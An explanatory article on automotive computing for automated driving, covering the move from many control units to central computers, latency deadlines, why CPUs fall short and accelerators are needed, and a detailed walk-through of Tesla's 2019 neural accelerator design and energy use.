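# Machine learning on car computers: multi-core processors, co-processors and the reliability of onboard AI

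## What computers does a car carry, and what must they do for automated driving?

Machine learning on car computers means running neural networks on processors inside a vehicle, so that software can detect other road users, choose a path, and control the steering and brakes. A neural network is a program that uses a very large number of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a list of pedestrians and their positions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, come from training on examples. Engineers train the network beforehand in data centres, and the car runs only the finished version. The network must run on board because a radio link to a distant computer can be slow or fail. The chips that run it must also survive summer heat, vibration and years of use.

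### From many control units to a few central computers

The traditional computer in a car is the electronic control unit (ECU), a small box built around a microcontroller, which is a cheap, slow processor with a little memory of its own. One ECU times the fuel injection, another fires the airbags, and another moves the windows. A car built this way has 40 to 100 ECUs, according to Erdogan and Sariaydin's *A Comparative Study of Automotive Electrical/Electronic (E/E) Architectures* (2025). The most advanced models have over 100, according to Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou's *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026). The units exchange short messages over shared wires called the CAN bus. Carmakers typically added a feature by adding another ECU, which meant more cable and another piece of software to maintain.

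This arrangement is poorly suited to cameras. A CAN bus carries at most about one million bits per second, in messages of up to eight bytes. A one-megapixel image at one byte per pixel is eight million bits, so sending it would occupy the whole bus for at least eight seconds. The microcontrollers are also too weak. *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), a literature review, lists computer vision for driving among the loads that push them to their limits.

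Carmakers first responded by grouping control units into domains, such as powertrain, body, infotainment and driver assistance, with a more capable controller in charge of each. *A Comparison of ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform* (2026) describes this layout as still the most widely deployed. Newer "zonal" cars group the electronics by location instead. A controller in each part of the car connects to nearby sensors and motors and links them to a central computer over a faster network. According to *Deterministic Task Scheduling in In-Vehicle Networks for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), sensors in some designs may connect directly to the central computer.

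BMW's recent cars have four large computers, which handle infotainment, automated driving, driving dynamics and the car's basic functions (Wu, Kirchner and colleagues, 2026, *From Code to Road*). Hanson (2025), writing for BMW, says the new layout saves 600 metres of wiring. InsideEVs reports that the electric-car maker Rivian went from 17 control units to seven and removed 1.6 miles of cable.

The S32N7, a chip that the Dutch company NXP introduced in January 2026, takes the merging further. One processor handles propulsion, vehicle dynamics, body electronics, safety functions and the gateway that passes messages between the car's networks (NXP, 2026). It can combine up to eight domains, according to the company's product sheet, *S32N7 Super-Integration Processor for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026). The chip has 20 general-purpose cores, a neural accelerator and a data accelerator, and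 Peddie (2026), in *NXP puts AI at the vehicle core*, expects it in production vehicles from 2027. Engineers use software to divide the chip into partitions, each with its own cores, memory and network connections. Circuits on the chip enforce the borders, so one partition can restart or take an update independently of the others (Hertz, *NXP Makes Its CES Reveal*, 2026).

Hertz places the S32N7 between the powerful driving and infotainment computers on one side and the motors and valves on the other, where it coordinates the vehicle's behaviour. Its neural accelerator handles many small tasks, such as predicting when a part will need maintenance.

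When functions share a chip, a program that moves the windows may slow down one that works the brakes, unless something prevents it. This could not happen when each function had its own computer. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that avionics designers can afford isolated hardware for each function, but makers of mass-produced cars cannot. A highly automated car runs dozens of neural networks, which have to share a chip to keep costs down.

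### The parts of a driving computer

A CPU core is the general-purpose part of a computer. It works through a program's instructions in order and handles decisions well, such as "if the door is open, do not move off". A multi-core processor puts several of these cores on one chip so that different programs can run at the same time.

A graphics processor, or GPU, contains many simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Designers built it to compute pixels for computer graphics, but neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. A neural accelerator (often NPU, for neural processing unit) is more specialized. It consists mostly of circuits that multiply and add large arrays of numbers, and it cannot run an operating system or an ordinary program. Both are co-processors, which means that a CPU core prepares their work, hands it over and collects the result.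 Dividing one application among different kinds of processor in this way is called heterogeneous computing.

Nearly all of these parts are now on a system-on-chip (SoC), a single piece of silicon that holds CPU cores, co-processors, memory controllers and the connections to cameras and networks. The S32N7 is an SoC, and the computer that runs the neural networks for driving usually has one or more larger SoCs.

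Main memory sits in separate chips next to the SoC. It holds gigabytes, enough for the camera images and all the weights, but it is slow compared with the processor. Fetching a number from it can take a hundred nanoseconds, or 200 cycles for a core running at two billion cycles per second. Chips therefore include caches, small, fast memories that keep copies of recently used data close to the cores. A program runs much more slowly when another program has pushed its data out of the cache.

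Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move to and from main memory. Suppose a network has 500 million weights of one byte each and runs 20 times a second. If the chip has to fetch the weights from main memory for every run, that takes 10 billion bytes per second, not counting the image data.

Chipmakers advertise arithmetic speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. The basic step of a neural network is the multiply-accumulate (MAC), one multiplication followed by one addition, which usually counts as two operations. An accelerator with 10,000 MAC circuits, each completing one step per cycle at a billion cycles per second, would have a rating of

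10,000 × 2 × 1,000,000,000 = 20 trillion operations per second, or 20 TOPS.

A chip's TOPS rating (trillions of operations per second) is a peak, reached only if every circuit receives new numbers on every cycle. A chip with too little memory bandwidth cannot supply them that fast. The rating also depends on how many bits each number has, because circuits for 4-bit numbers are smaller than those for 16-bit numbers, so more of them fit on the chip. Two chips with the same rating can therefore run the same network at very different speeds.

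### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of the car. Light from the scene falls on a camera's image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells usually covered by tiny coloured filters. The sensor outputs one number per cell. An image processor on the SoC turns these numbers into a usable picture by reconstructing the full colours, reducing noise, and evening out bright and dark areas, then writes the frame to main memory.

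Zhang and colleagues divide the rest into five stages. Perception combines the camera frame with data from other sensors to describe the surroundings: a pedestrian, a parked van, two lane markings, a green light. Localisation works out where the car and these objects are. Prediction forecasts how the objects will move, for example that the pedestrian will probably be in the car's lane in a second and a half. Planning computes a series of points for the car to pass through, here a short line that ends before the crossing. Control turns those points into commands to steer, accelerate or, in this case, brake.

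Older control units still operate the brakes. In a converted Volkswagen van, Wu and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, installed two gateway units between the central computer and the original electronics. One is the normal route, and the other is a fallback with limited functions. The gateways check that each incoming value is valid, and the original control units then brake and steer the van. The commands travel over CAN, which would need eight seconds to carry a small picture but carries a braking command of a few bytes in well under a millisecond.

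All of the computing for a frame has to finish within about 100 milliseconds. A camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers a new one every 33 milliseconds, so the computer works on several frames at once, planning from one while it still runs perception on the next. A chip can therefore keep up with the camera and still take too long on each frame.

Some newer driving systems replace the separate programs for perception, prediction and planning with a single end-to-end network that takes in camera images and outputs a path. Engineers train this network largely on recordings of human driving, adjusting all its weights together until its paths resemble the ones people drove. The image processing before the network and the control after it generally stay the same, as do the gateways and brake units.

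A single network loses less information than a series of separate programs. A perception program that passes on only a box labelled "pedestrian" discards the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone, which a single network can learn to use. But with a single network, engineers lose intermediate results that they could check. They can easily compare a list of detected pedestrians with the video, and a separate program can test a planned path against the list. Some designers train the network to output such a list alongside the path, although nothing guarantees that the path depends on the list. Vision-language-action models, the largest networks of this kind, may also produce a line of written reasoning before the path, but the path may not depend on that reasoning either.

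Zhang and colleagues use "end-to-end" more loosely, to mean the whole chain from sensor to actuator, which contains dozens of networks.

### Who takes over when the computer fails

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 means no driving automation. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as motorway traffic jams, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system is also limited to certain conditions, but it doesn't need a person ready to take over. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because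 it acts only for a moment. Waymo's driverless taxis are at Level 4, as Božović's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (2026) assumes.

The computer's duties change most between Levels 2 and 4. If a camera fails in a Level 1 or 2 car, the computer must detect the fault and warn the driver, but the system may switch off because the driver is already in charge. A Level 3 system, as SAE International defines it, can keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the driver to take over, so it needs enough working hardware to last that long. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself, even after a fault in its own equipment. In one of SAE's examples, a car loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach a stop. A faster chip does not provide this ability, so a Level 4 car needs spare power, spare computing and a way to tell which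 part has failed.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

### Late, miscomputed or mistaken

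Three unrelated problems can keep the car from braking for the pedestrian ahead, and fixing one often does not fix the others.

A correct result may still come too late. The planned path may end before the crossing, but if another program is using the memory at that moment, the command can reach the brakes after the car has covered the distance. Zhang and colleagues consider a small risk of this acceptable. They argue that a separate function can still bring the car to a controlled stop, and that limited hardware does more good running extra networks for rare situations than guarding against every delay. Their first argument is weaker than it looks. SAE International describes that backup as a stop in the car's own path, meant for when a person does not respond to a request or a failure incapacitates the driving system, and a single late frame fits neither case.

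The hardware may compute the wrong number. A particle strike can flip a bit in memory, or an ageing circuit can occasionally produce a wrong sum. Even if the network is sound and the result arrives on time, one changed value among billions of multiplications can cause the system to miss a pedestrian. One way to detect such errors is to run the same instructions on two cores and compare the results.

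The network can also be wrong when the chip works perfectly and on schedule. For example, it may classify a person in a dark coat as a shadow because its training examples included few people like that. Two cores running this network will produce the same mistake. SAE International makes a related distinction for Levels 1 and 2, where a "system failure" is a malfunction and does not include temporary lapses caused by design limits. Only testing on a wide range of scenes can show how often a network makes such mistakes, and the results apply to the car only if its chip produces the same outputs as the computer used for testing.

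## Why are multi-core processors not enough?

A CPU core can run any neural network, but slowly, and a car that plans from an old camera frame responds to traffic that has since moved. Designers usually allow 100 milliseconds between the arrival of sensor data and the driving decision. In a 2018 experiment, a server with 16 CPU cores needed up to nine seconds.

### Where the 100 ms deadline comes from

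In *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018), Lin, Zhang and colleagues used studies of human drivers to set a speed requirement for automated cars. People take about 600 ms to react when they expect an interruption and 850 ms when they do not. To avoid an accident, a typical driver needs 0.96 seconds to release the accelerator and 2.2 seconds to reach full braking. The fastest human actions take 100 to 150 ms. Lin and colleagues reasoned that an automated car should react faster than a person, so it should process the traffic scene within 100 ms, at least ten times a second.

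At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres per second, or 2.8 metres in 100 ms. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, write the stopping distance as

d = v² / (2a) + vL,

where v is the speed, a is the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce, and L is the delay between sensing and braking. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, a car at 100 km/h needs 48 metres to stop once the brakes act. A delay of 100 ms adds 2.8 metres, and a human delay of 850 ms adds nearly 24.

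This makes 100 ms a cautious target, but it does not show that 110 ms is dangerous, since ordinary drivers are several times slower. To find the delay at which driving fails, Weng and Yun added delay to a network that controlled a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car finished at least 11 of its 12 runs. At 200 ms, it finished one at most and collided in 83 to 100% of runs. The test was small, and at delays of 100 ms or more the network also issued commands less often, which may have contributed to the failures.

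The tolerable delay also depends on the situation. *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) staged four dangerous situations and delayed the control commands by increasing amounts until the car crashed. When a vehicle 10 metres ahead braked suddenly, the car could tolerate a delay of 622 ms at 20 km/h and 411 ms at 35 km/h. The limit was 236 ms when a vehicle cut in 4.7 metres ahead, and 160 ms when a hazard was hidden until it was 3.9 metres away. All four situations took place at 35 km/h or less, so the results give little indication of the tolerable delay on motorways.

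Some production cars take much longer than 100 ms. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes the driving computer of a Sony Honda Mobility car, which takes 296 ms on average from the camera's exposure to the planned path, against a budget of 350 ms. The computer still starts on new data every 100 ms, because it works on several frames at once. It outputs a path covering the next five seconds, which probably stays usable for longer than the direct steering and braking commands in the simulator test.

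### Running the driving software on 16 cores

Lin and colleagues built a complete driving system from the best public programs of the time and ran it on KITTI, a set of recordings from real streets. Each video frame goes to two programs at once. The detector, a neural network called YOLO, divides the image into regions and predicts which vehicles, bicycles, traffic signs and pedestrians they contain. The localiser, ORB-SLAM, is a conventional program that picks out distinctive points in the image, describes each one in numbers, and matches the descriptions against a stored map to find the car's position.

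A second network, GOTURN, then tracks each detected object from one frame to the next. A fusion program places these objects and the car in the same coordinate system, and a planner from Autoware, an open-source driving system, computes the path.

The server had two Intel Xeon processors with eight cores each. For each program, Lin and colleagues reported the 99.99th percentile of the delay, which only one frame in 10,000 exceeds. Detection took 7,734 ms, tracking 1,334 ms and localisation 294 ms. Fusion and planning together took less than 1 ms. Tracking has to wait for detection, while localisation runs in parallel, so the total delay is about 9.1 seconds. A car at 100 km/h would travel about 250 metres in that time.

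They then moved the three slow tasks to other hardware. The options were a GPU (Nvidia's Titan X), a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) and a set of dedicated chips. Engineers can reconfigure an FPGA's circuits after manufacture, while each dedicated chip has circuits for a single job. The table gives the mean delay in milliseconds, followed by the 99.99th percentile.

| Hardware | Detection | Tracking | Localisation |
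|---|---|---|---|
| 16-core server | 7,150 / 7,734 | 799 / 1,334 | 40.8 / 294 |
| GPU | 11.2 / 14.3 | 5.5 / 6.4 | 20.3 / 54.0 |
| FPGA | 369.6 / 369.6 | 536.0 / 536.0 | 27.1 / 27.1 |
| Dedicated chips (estimated) | 95.9 / 95.9 | 1.8 / 1.8 | 10.1 / 10.1 |

The FPGA was too slow for both networks because it had only 256 multiplier blocks. With all three tasks on GPUs, the 99.99th-percentile end-to-end latency fell from 9.1 seconds to 54 ms, which is how long localisation took. The best combination took 16.1 ms, with detection on a GPU (14.3 ms) followed by tracking on a dedicated chip (1.8 ms), while localisation finished in the meantime on another dedicated chip. No combination that met the deadline at the 99.99th percentile used the CPU for any of the three tasks.

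The 16.1 ms figure is partly an estimate. Lin and colleagues measured the CPU, GPU and FPGA on real machines, but for the dedicated chips they scaled up published results for two neural network accelerators and simulated a localisation circuit they had designed. Some systems met the deadline with full-HD images (1080p), but none did at the next resolution up (1440p), although sharper images improve detection.

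### Why the average delay misleads

Localisation on the server took 40.8 ms on average, well inside the deadline, but 294 ms at the 99.99th percentile. A car with detection and tracking on GPUs and localisation on the CPU would therefore meet the deadline on average but still miss it regularly, because at ten frames a second, one frame in 10,000 comes about every 17 minutes. The slow frames probably occur when ORB-SLAM cannot match the scene to the car's predicted position and searches a wider part of the map.

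Average delays can lead engineers to focus on the wrong program. In *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ranked the parts of a driving system by maximum, average and tail delay and got different orders. For example, the program that maps occupied space around the car had a high maximum delay but low average and tail delays. They prefer the maximum as a guide to safety, although a measured maximum covers only the conditions that occurred during the test.

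The run time of a neural network also varies. For example, a crowded street can take more computation to process than an empty one. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements in which the 99th percentile of a network's run time was up to 3.3 times the mean.

### The cost in power and driving range

Faster hardware uses electricity that would otherwise move the car. Lin and colleagues assumed eight cameras, each with its own copy of the computing hardware. On GPUs the three tasks drew 162 watts per camera, or about 1,300 watts in total. Storing a detailed 41-terabyte map of the United States added 110 watts. They placed the computer in the passenger cabin because other parts of a car can get too hot for ordinary chips. The air conditioning then has to remove the computer's heat, which adds 77 watts for every 100 watts of computing and storage.

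The total is about 2,500 watts, enough to shorten the range of a Chevrolet Bolt electric car by up to 12%. With dedicated chips, the loss is about 2%.

The GPU figure is probably too high, because it is calculated as if every GPU were busy all the time. Detection took 11.2 ms per frame on a GPU, so at ten frames a second, one GPU could have run the detector for several cameras. The GPU drew 54 watts during detection, or about 0.6 joules per frame. The estimate for a dedicated chip is 7.9 watts for 95.9 ms, or about 0.8 joules. The CPU drew 51 watts but took seven seconds, so it used roughly 600 times as much energy per frame as the GPU.

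### Why CPU cores are slow at this work

A CPU core uses most of its circuits and energy to handle instructions. It fetches each instruction from memory, decodes it, and checks which earlier results it depends on. It also predicts which way the program will branch so it can start the next instructions early. This machinery suits programs that make many decisions, but a neural network consists almost entirely of multiply-accumulates (MACs) in an order that engineers know in advance, so most of the machinery is wasted on it. Handling an instruction can take far more energy than the multiplication itself.

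Vector instructions reduce a CPU's overhead per calculation by applying one instruction to eight or more numbers at once. GPUs and neural accelerators spread the overhead of each instruction over many more numbers.

CPU cores also have few arithmetic units. Each of the server's 16 cores could complete at most 16 MACs per cycle, or 256 in total. The Titan X has 3,584 simpler cores, which can each complete one MAC per cycle. Lin and colleagues list clock speeds of 3.2 billion cycles per second for the server and 1.4 billion for the Titan X, which give peak rates of about 0.8 and 5 trillion MACs per second. The GPU has about six times the server's peak arithmetic rate, and its memory bandwidth is eight times higher.

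Yet the GPU ran the detector about 640 times faster, a gap that the hardware alone cannot explain. In 11.2 ms the GPU can complete at most 56 billion MACs, which the 16 cores could in principle do in about 70 ms. The server took a hundred times longer than that, so the CPU version of the detector must have left most of the arithmetic units idle. Even a perfect CPU version would have used most of the 100 ms on detection for a single camera, so the case against the CPU holds, but by a smaller margin than the nine seconds suggest.

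The gap in arithmetic units has since widened. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (Sali, Meribout et al., 2025) reports that each chip in Tesla's HW4 computer, which went into cars from 2023, has 20 CPU cores and three neural accelerators. Together, the accelerators can complete 27,648 MACs per cycle, while the CPU cores would complete 320 even if each managed 16.

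### Amdahl's law

An accelerator speeds up only the part of a program that runs on it. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, states the consequence. If a fraction p of the running time moves to hardware that is s times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and S approaches 1/(1 − p).

In localisation, finding and describing the distinctive points in the image took 85.9% of the CPU time. This is a regular task that suits an accelerator. The remaining work took 5.8 ms of the 40.8 ms mean. If it stays on the CPU, localisation will take at least 5.8 ms on average, however fast the accelerator is, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 7.1.

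The dedicated chip's 10.1 ms is a fourfold speed-up, but the figure is simulated and probably optimistic for the slowest frames. Lin and colleagues give the same figure for the mean and the 99.99th percentile, although software left on the CPU would take longer on some frames than on others.

The limit applies only if the rest of the program runs at the same speed as before. The detector spent 99.4% of its CPU time in the neural network, so by the same calculation the rest should take 43 ms. The GPU version took 11.2 ms in total, so the rest must have become faster too.

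### Delays outside the neural networks

Amdahl's law also applies to a whole vehicle. *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles* (Yu, Hu et al., 2020) reports delays measured in small driverless shuttles and two-seat pods that the company PerceptIn had put into service in the United States, Japan, China and Switzerland. The vehicles travel at no more than 20 miles per hour, and their computer combines a desktop CPU and GPU with an FPGA. The computer took 164 ms on average, and 740 ms at worst, to turn sensor input into a control command. Sending the command to the brakes and waiting for them to respond added only about 20 ms.

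Almost half of the 164 ms was spent on sensing, before any neural network ran. Most of that time was spent turning raw camera data into usable pictures and running the software that moves them into memory. Even if everything else took no time, sensing would still take about 80 ms, so the computer would be only about twice as fast. Lin and colleagues did not count this delay because their images came from recordings.

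At their typical speed of 5.6 metres per second, the shuttles can avoid an obstacle 5 metres away with a delay of 164 ms. Braking accounts for 4 of those metres. The worst-case delay raises the required distance to 8.3 metres. As a safeguard, radar and sonar signals go straight to the vehicle's control unit, which can brake within 30 ms without waiting for the main computer.

Planning took only 3 ms on the CPU because the vehicles choose a lane and do not plan their exact position within it. A more precise planner from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, took 100 ms on the same machine. Moving localisation from the GPU to the FPGA cut the total delay by 23%. Localisation time fell from 31 to 24 ms, and the time for the detection and depth programs still on the GPU fell from 120 to 77 ms because they no longer had to share it.

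Passing data between programs can take longer than sensing. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured a full-size test vehicle running Autoware on a 32-core server processor. The system took 522 ms on average to get from sensor data to a decision, and 1,037 ms at the 99th percentile. Messages between programs took 369 ms of the average, mainly for converting data to a common format, copying it, and converting it back. This is CPU work, so faster network hardware would not speed it up. Even if every algorithm ran instantly, the system would be only 1.4 times faster.

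He and Shi replaced the messages with a shared area of memory that the programs read directly. On the vehicle they did this only for localisation, which then produced 9.5 positions a second instead of 7.5. They estimate that the same change throughout would cut the mean delay to 290 ms.

### What has changed since 2018

The detector in the 2018 system had about 50 million weights, while the largest driving models now have billions. Networks also now do tasks that conventional programs used to do, including planning in the Sony Honda car. CPU cores are therefore much further from being able to run all this than they were in 2018.

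The CPU still handles the work between neural networks. Sali and colleagues describe the CPU cores in Nvidia's Orin driving chip as mainly for high-level control. In systems with GPUs, the CPU launches each piece of GPU work, so it can decide which waiting network runs first. *UrgenGo* (2025) develops this approach. In the Sony Honda car, neural accelerators run the networks, while eight CPU cores on each main chip turn the networks' raw outputs into tracked objects and lanes, combine results from different sensors, and coordinate more than 50 software components.

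Those tasks can overload the CPU even when the accelerators are fast enough. In an early version of the car's software, Saito and colleagues found that the CPU cores on the first chip had no capacity left, so they had to move the planner to the second chip. Data then had to cross a link between the chips, with unpredictable delays. The program that combined the sensor results also ran on a fixed schedule, so one late input could add 100 ms of delay.

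In the revised system, sign recognition and other secondary tasks run on the second chip, the planner is back on the first, and the combining program starts as soon as matching data arrives. The 296 ms average delay comes from this version and was measured only in stationary and predefined scenes. The CPU's work grows with the number of objects and lanes, so the delay could be longer in dense traffic.

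## How does a neural accelerator work?

A neural accelerator consists mainly of thousands of multiply-accumulate (MAC) circuits and a large memory on the same chip. It leaves out most of the instruction-handling circuits that slow a CPU core down. The hard part of the design is supplying the MAC circuits with numbers fast enough.

The accelerator in Tesla's 2019 driving chip is a good example because the company published its design in unusual detail. Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2019) presented it in *Computer and Redundancy Solution for the Full Self-Driving Computer* at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on processors. Tesla has installed a newer, faster computer in its cars since 2023, and in January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that the 2019 computer is not powerful enough for unsupervised driving, as Electrek (2025) reported.

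Each chip has 12 CPU cores, a small GPU and two identical accelerators, and each computer has two chips for redundancy. The figures below are for one accelerator unless otherwise noted.

### Convolution as nested loops

Tesla's networks consisted almost entirely of convolutions when the company designed the chip. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of number grids, called channels. In the first layer the channels are the colours of the camera picture, and in later layers each channel shows where some learned pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears.

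The layer slides a small window, often 3 × 3 cells, across the whole stack. At each position it multiplies every number inside the window, in all the input channels, by a weight, and adds up the products. The sum becomes one cell of an output channel. Every output channel has its own set of weights, which stay the same at all positions. Written as a program, this is seven loops, one inside the other:

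```
for each image
  for each output channel c
    for each output row y
      for each output column x
        for each input channel i
          for each window row v
            for each window column u
              out[c,y,x] += weight[c,i,v,u] * in[i,y+v,x+u]
```

The last line is one MAC. Suppose a layer has an output of 192 rows and 320 columns, 96 input channels, 192 output channels and a 3 × 3 window. It needs

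192 × 320 × 192 × 96 × 3 × 3 = 10.2 billion MACs.

A CPU core that completes 16 MACs per cycle at 3.2 billion cycles per second would take 0.2 seconds to compute this one layer, even if it never stalled, and driving networks have dozens of layers.

### 96 positions for 96 channels at once

The order of the loops does not change the sums, so engineers can choose the order that suits the hardware. Bannon and colleagues merged the loops over rows and columns into one list of output positions. The accelerator processes 96 positions and 96 output channels at a time on a 96 by 96 grid of MAC circuits. Each column of the grid handles one position and each row handles one output channel, so the grid works on all 9,216 combinations at once.

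The loops over the input channels and the window remain, and they advance by one step per cycle. In each step, all the circuits in a column need the same input number and all the circuits in a row need the same weight, so the accelerator sends 96 input numbers down the columns and 96 weights along the rows. These 192 bytes are enough for 9,216 multiplications. If each circuit fetched its own two numbers, the grid would need 18,432 bytes per cycle, or about 37 trillion bytes per second.

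Each circuit adds its product to a running total that stays inside the circuit. After 96 × 3 × 3 = 864 cycles the grid holds 9,216 finished sums, and the accelerator starts on the next 96 positions. IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2022) calls this arrangement "output stationary". It avoids moving partial sums to memory and back at every step.

Google's accelerators share numbers through a systolic array, in which each circuit passes its numbers to its neighbour. WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip* explains that Tesla's grid instead sends numbers to a whole row or column at once, and nothing moves from circuit to circuit.

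Merging rows and columns also keeps the grid full. If the accelerator went row by row, it would need four passes for each row of 320 positions, and the last pass would use only 32 of the 96 columns. The 192 rows would take 768 passes, while the merged list of 61,440 positions takes exactly 640.

### From peak rate to the time for one layer

The peak rate follows from the size of the grid and the clock speed of 2 billion cycles per second. With each MAC counted as two operations, it is

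96 × 96 × 2 × 2,000,000,000 = 36.9 trillion operations per second, or 36.9 TOPS.

The example layer needs 640 passes for each group of 96 output channels. It has two such groups, and each pass takes 864 cycles:

640 × 2 × 864 = 1,105,920 cycles, or 0.55 milliseconds.

Tesla aimed to keep the MAC circuits about 80% busy, and at that rate the layer takes 0.69 milliseconds. According to WikiChip Fuse, Tesla usually met or exceeded this target.

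The example fits the grid exactly because 192 is a multiple of 96. A layer with 100 output channels would also need two groups, but the second would use only four of the grid's 96 rows, so the circuits would be busy at most 52% of the time. Engineers who design a network for a particular accelerator therefore choose layer sizes that fit its grid.

The accelerator also needs very few instructions. It has only eight kinds, and one instruction of up to 256 bytes can describe a whole convolution (Cutress, 2019, *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*). For the example layer, a CPU whose vector instructions each handle eight numbers would have to fetch and decode over a billion instructions.

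### Why sharing numbers saves power

Moving a number usually takes more energy than multiplying it. Tesla's slides cite *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014), which estimated the energy of basic operations on chips with 45-nanometre circuits. The table gives some of the estimates in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
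| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 8 bytes from a 1 MB on-chip memory | 100 |
| Read 8 bytes from main memory | 1,300 to 2,600 |

An 8-bit multiplication followed by a 32-bit addition uses about 0.3 picojoules of energy. Reading one byte uses about 12.5 picojoules from on-chip memory and 160 to 325 from main memory, so a read from main memory uses 500 to 1,000 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

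By these figures, sharing greatly reduces the energy the example layer uses. If each MAC read its input number and its weight from main memory, one run of the layer would take 3.3 to 6.6 joules, or 100 to 200 watts at 30 frames a second. With on-chip memory but no sharing, the layer would take about 0.26 joules, or 8 watts. In Tesla's arrangement, 9,216 MACs share 192 bytes, so reading takes about 0.26 picojoules per MAC, slightly less than the arithmetic. The whole layer then takes about 0.006 joules, or 0.17 watts.

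This calculation is rough because Tesla's chip has newer 14-nanometre circuits and a larger memory than the one in the table. Published power figures for the real accelerator are of the same order, but they differ by a factor of two. WikiChip Fuse reports 7.5 watts per accelerator, which is 0.4 picojoules per MAC at the peak rate. WikiChip's *FSD Chip* reports 15 watts for all the accelerators in the two-chip computer, which would be 3.75 watts each. Real networks run below the peak rate, so they use somewhat more energy per MAC than either figure implies.

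Newer manufacturing has made sharing more valuable. McLellan (2021), in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, summarises Google's update of Horowitz's energy estimates for 7-nanometre circuits. Energy use fell by a factor of 2.6 on average for operations, but only 1.3 to 2.4 for on-chip memory. It fell by a factor of 6.3 for main memory, mainly because data-centre chips have stacks of memory beside the processor. A car with conventional memory chips, like Tesla's 2019 computer, does not get that gain.

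According to the 2016 paper *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System*, an efficient accelerator needs main memory to sit idle most of the time, and only programs that reuse their data very heavily make this possible. The paper calls this state "dark memory". Convolution reuses data this heavily. In the example layer, the accelerator uses each weight 61,440 times per image, once for every output position.

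### What happens to the sums

The grid multiplies 8-bit integers because they need less energy and smaller circuits than longer numbers, and the same wires can carry twice as many of them as 16-bit numbers. Rounding the weights to 8 bits can change a network's answers, so engineers have to test for this. The running totals need more bits. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, and Tesla's 30-bit totals can hold more than 32,000 products of that size without overflowing. The example layer adds only 864 products to each total.

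The next layer also takes 8-bit inputs, so the accelerator has to reduce each sum to 8 bits. It sends the sums to a vector unit, which processes a row of 96 at once. This unit multiplies each sum by a scale factor, adds an offset, rounds the result, and clips values outside the 8-bit range. In the same pass it applies the activation function, a simple non-linear step without which many layers would be no more powerful than one. The usual choice at the time was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A pooling unit can then shrink the grid by replacing each small block of cells with its largest or average value. To calculate an average, it multiplies by a stored reciprocal, because division is slow.

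These extra units matter even though MACs make up 99.7% of the operations in Tesla's example network, because Amdahl's law applies inside the accelerator too. The grid completes the 997 MACs in every 1,000 operations in about a tenth of a cycle. If an ordinary circuit handled the other three operations one at a time, they would take three cycles, and the grid would be idle 97% of the time. The vector unit processes 96 numbers per cycle, so it needs only about 0.03 cycles for those three operations.

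Unloading the grid could also slow it down, because moving out 96 rows takes 96 cycles. If the MAC circuits had to stop during that time, the example layer would run at 90% of the peak rate. A layer with a 1 × 1 window and 96 input channels finishes its sums in 96 cycles, so it would run at 50%.

### The on-chip memory and single images

Each accelerator has 32 MB of on-chip memory. The example layer has 5.9 MB of input, 0.2 MB of weights and 11.8 MB of output, so all of it fits. The next layer uses the output as its input, and then the accelerator can overwrite it.

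The on-chip memory can deliver 384 bytes per cycle, or 768 billion bytes per second. Main memory delivers at most 68 billion bytes per second, which the CPU cores, the GPU and both accelerators share. Moving the example layer's data through main memory once would take 0.26 milliseconds, almost half as long as the computation. By Horowitz's estimates, it would also use 0.003 to 0.006 joules, which could double the energy for the layer.

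According to WikiChip Fuse, the accelerator does not use main memory once it has loaded its data, though this can only be true of networks small enough to fit in its own memory. WikiChip describes a compiler that translates a network into the accelerator's instructions and schedules reads from main memory so that the data arrives before the grid needs it.

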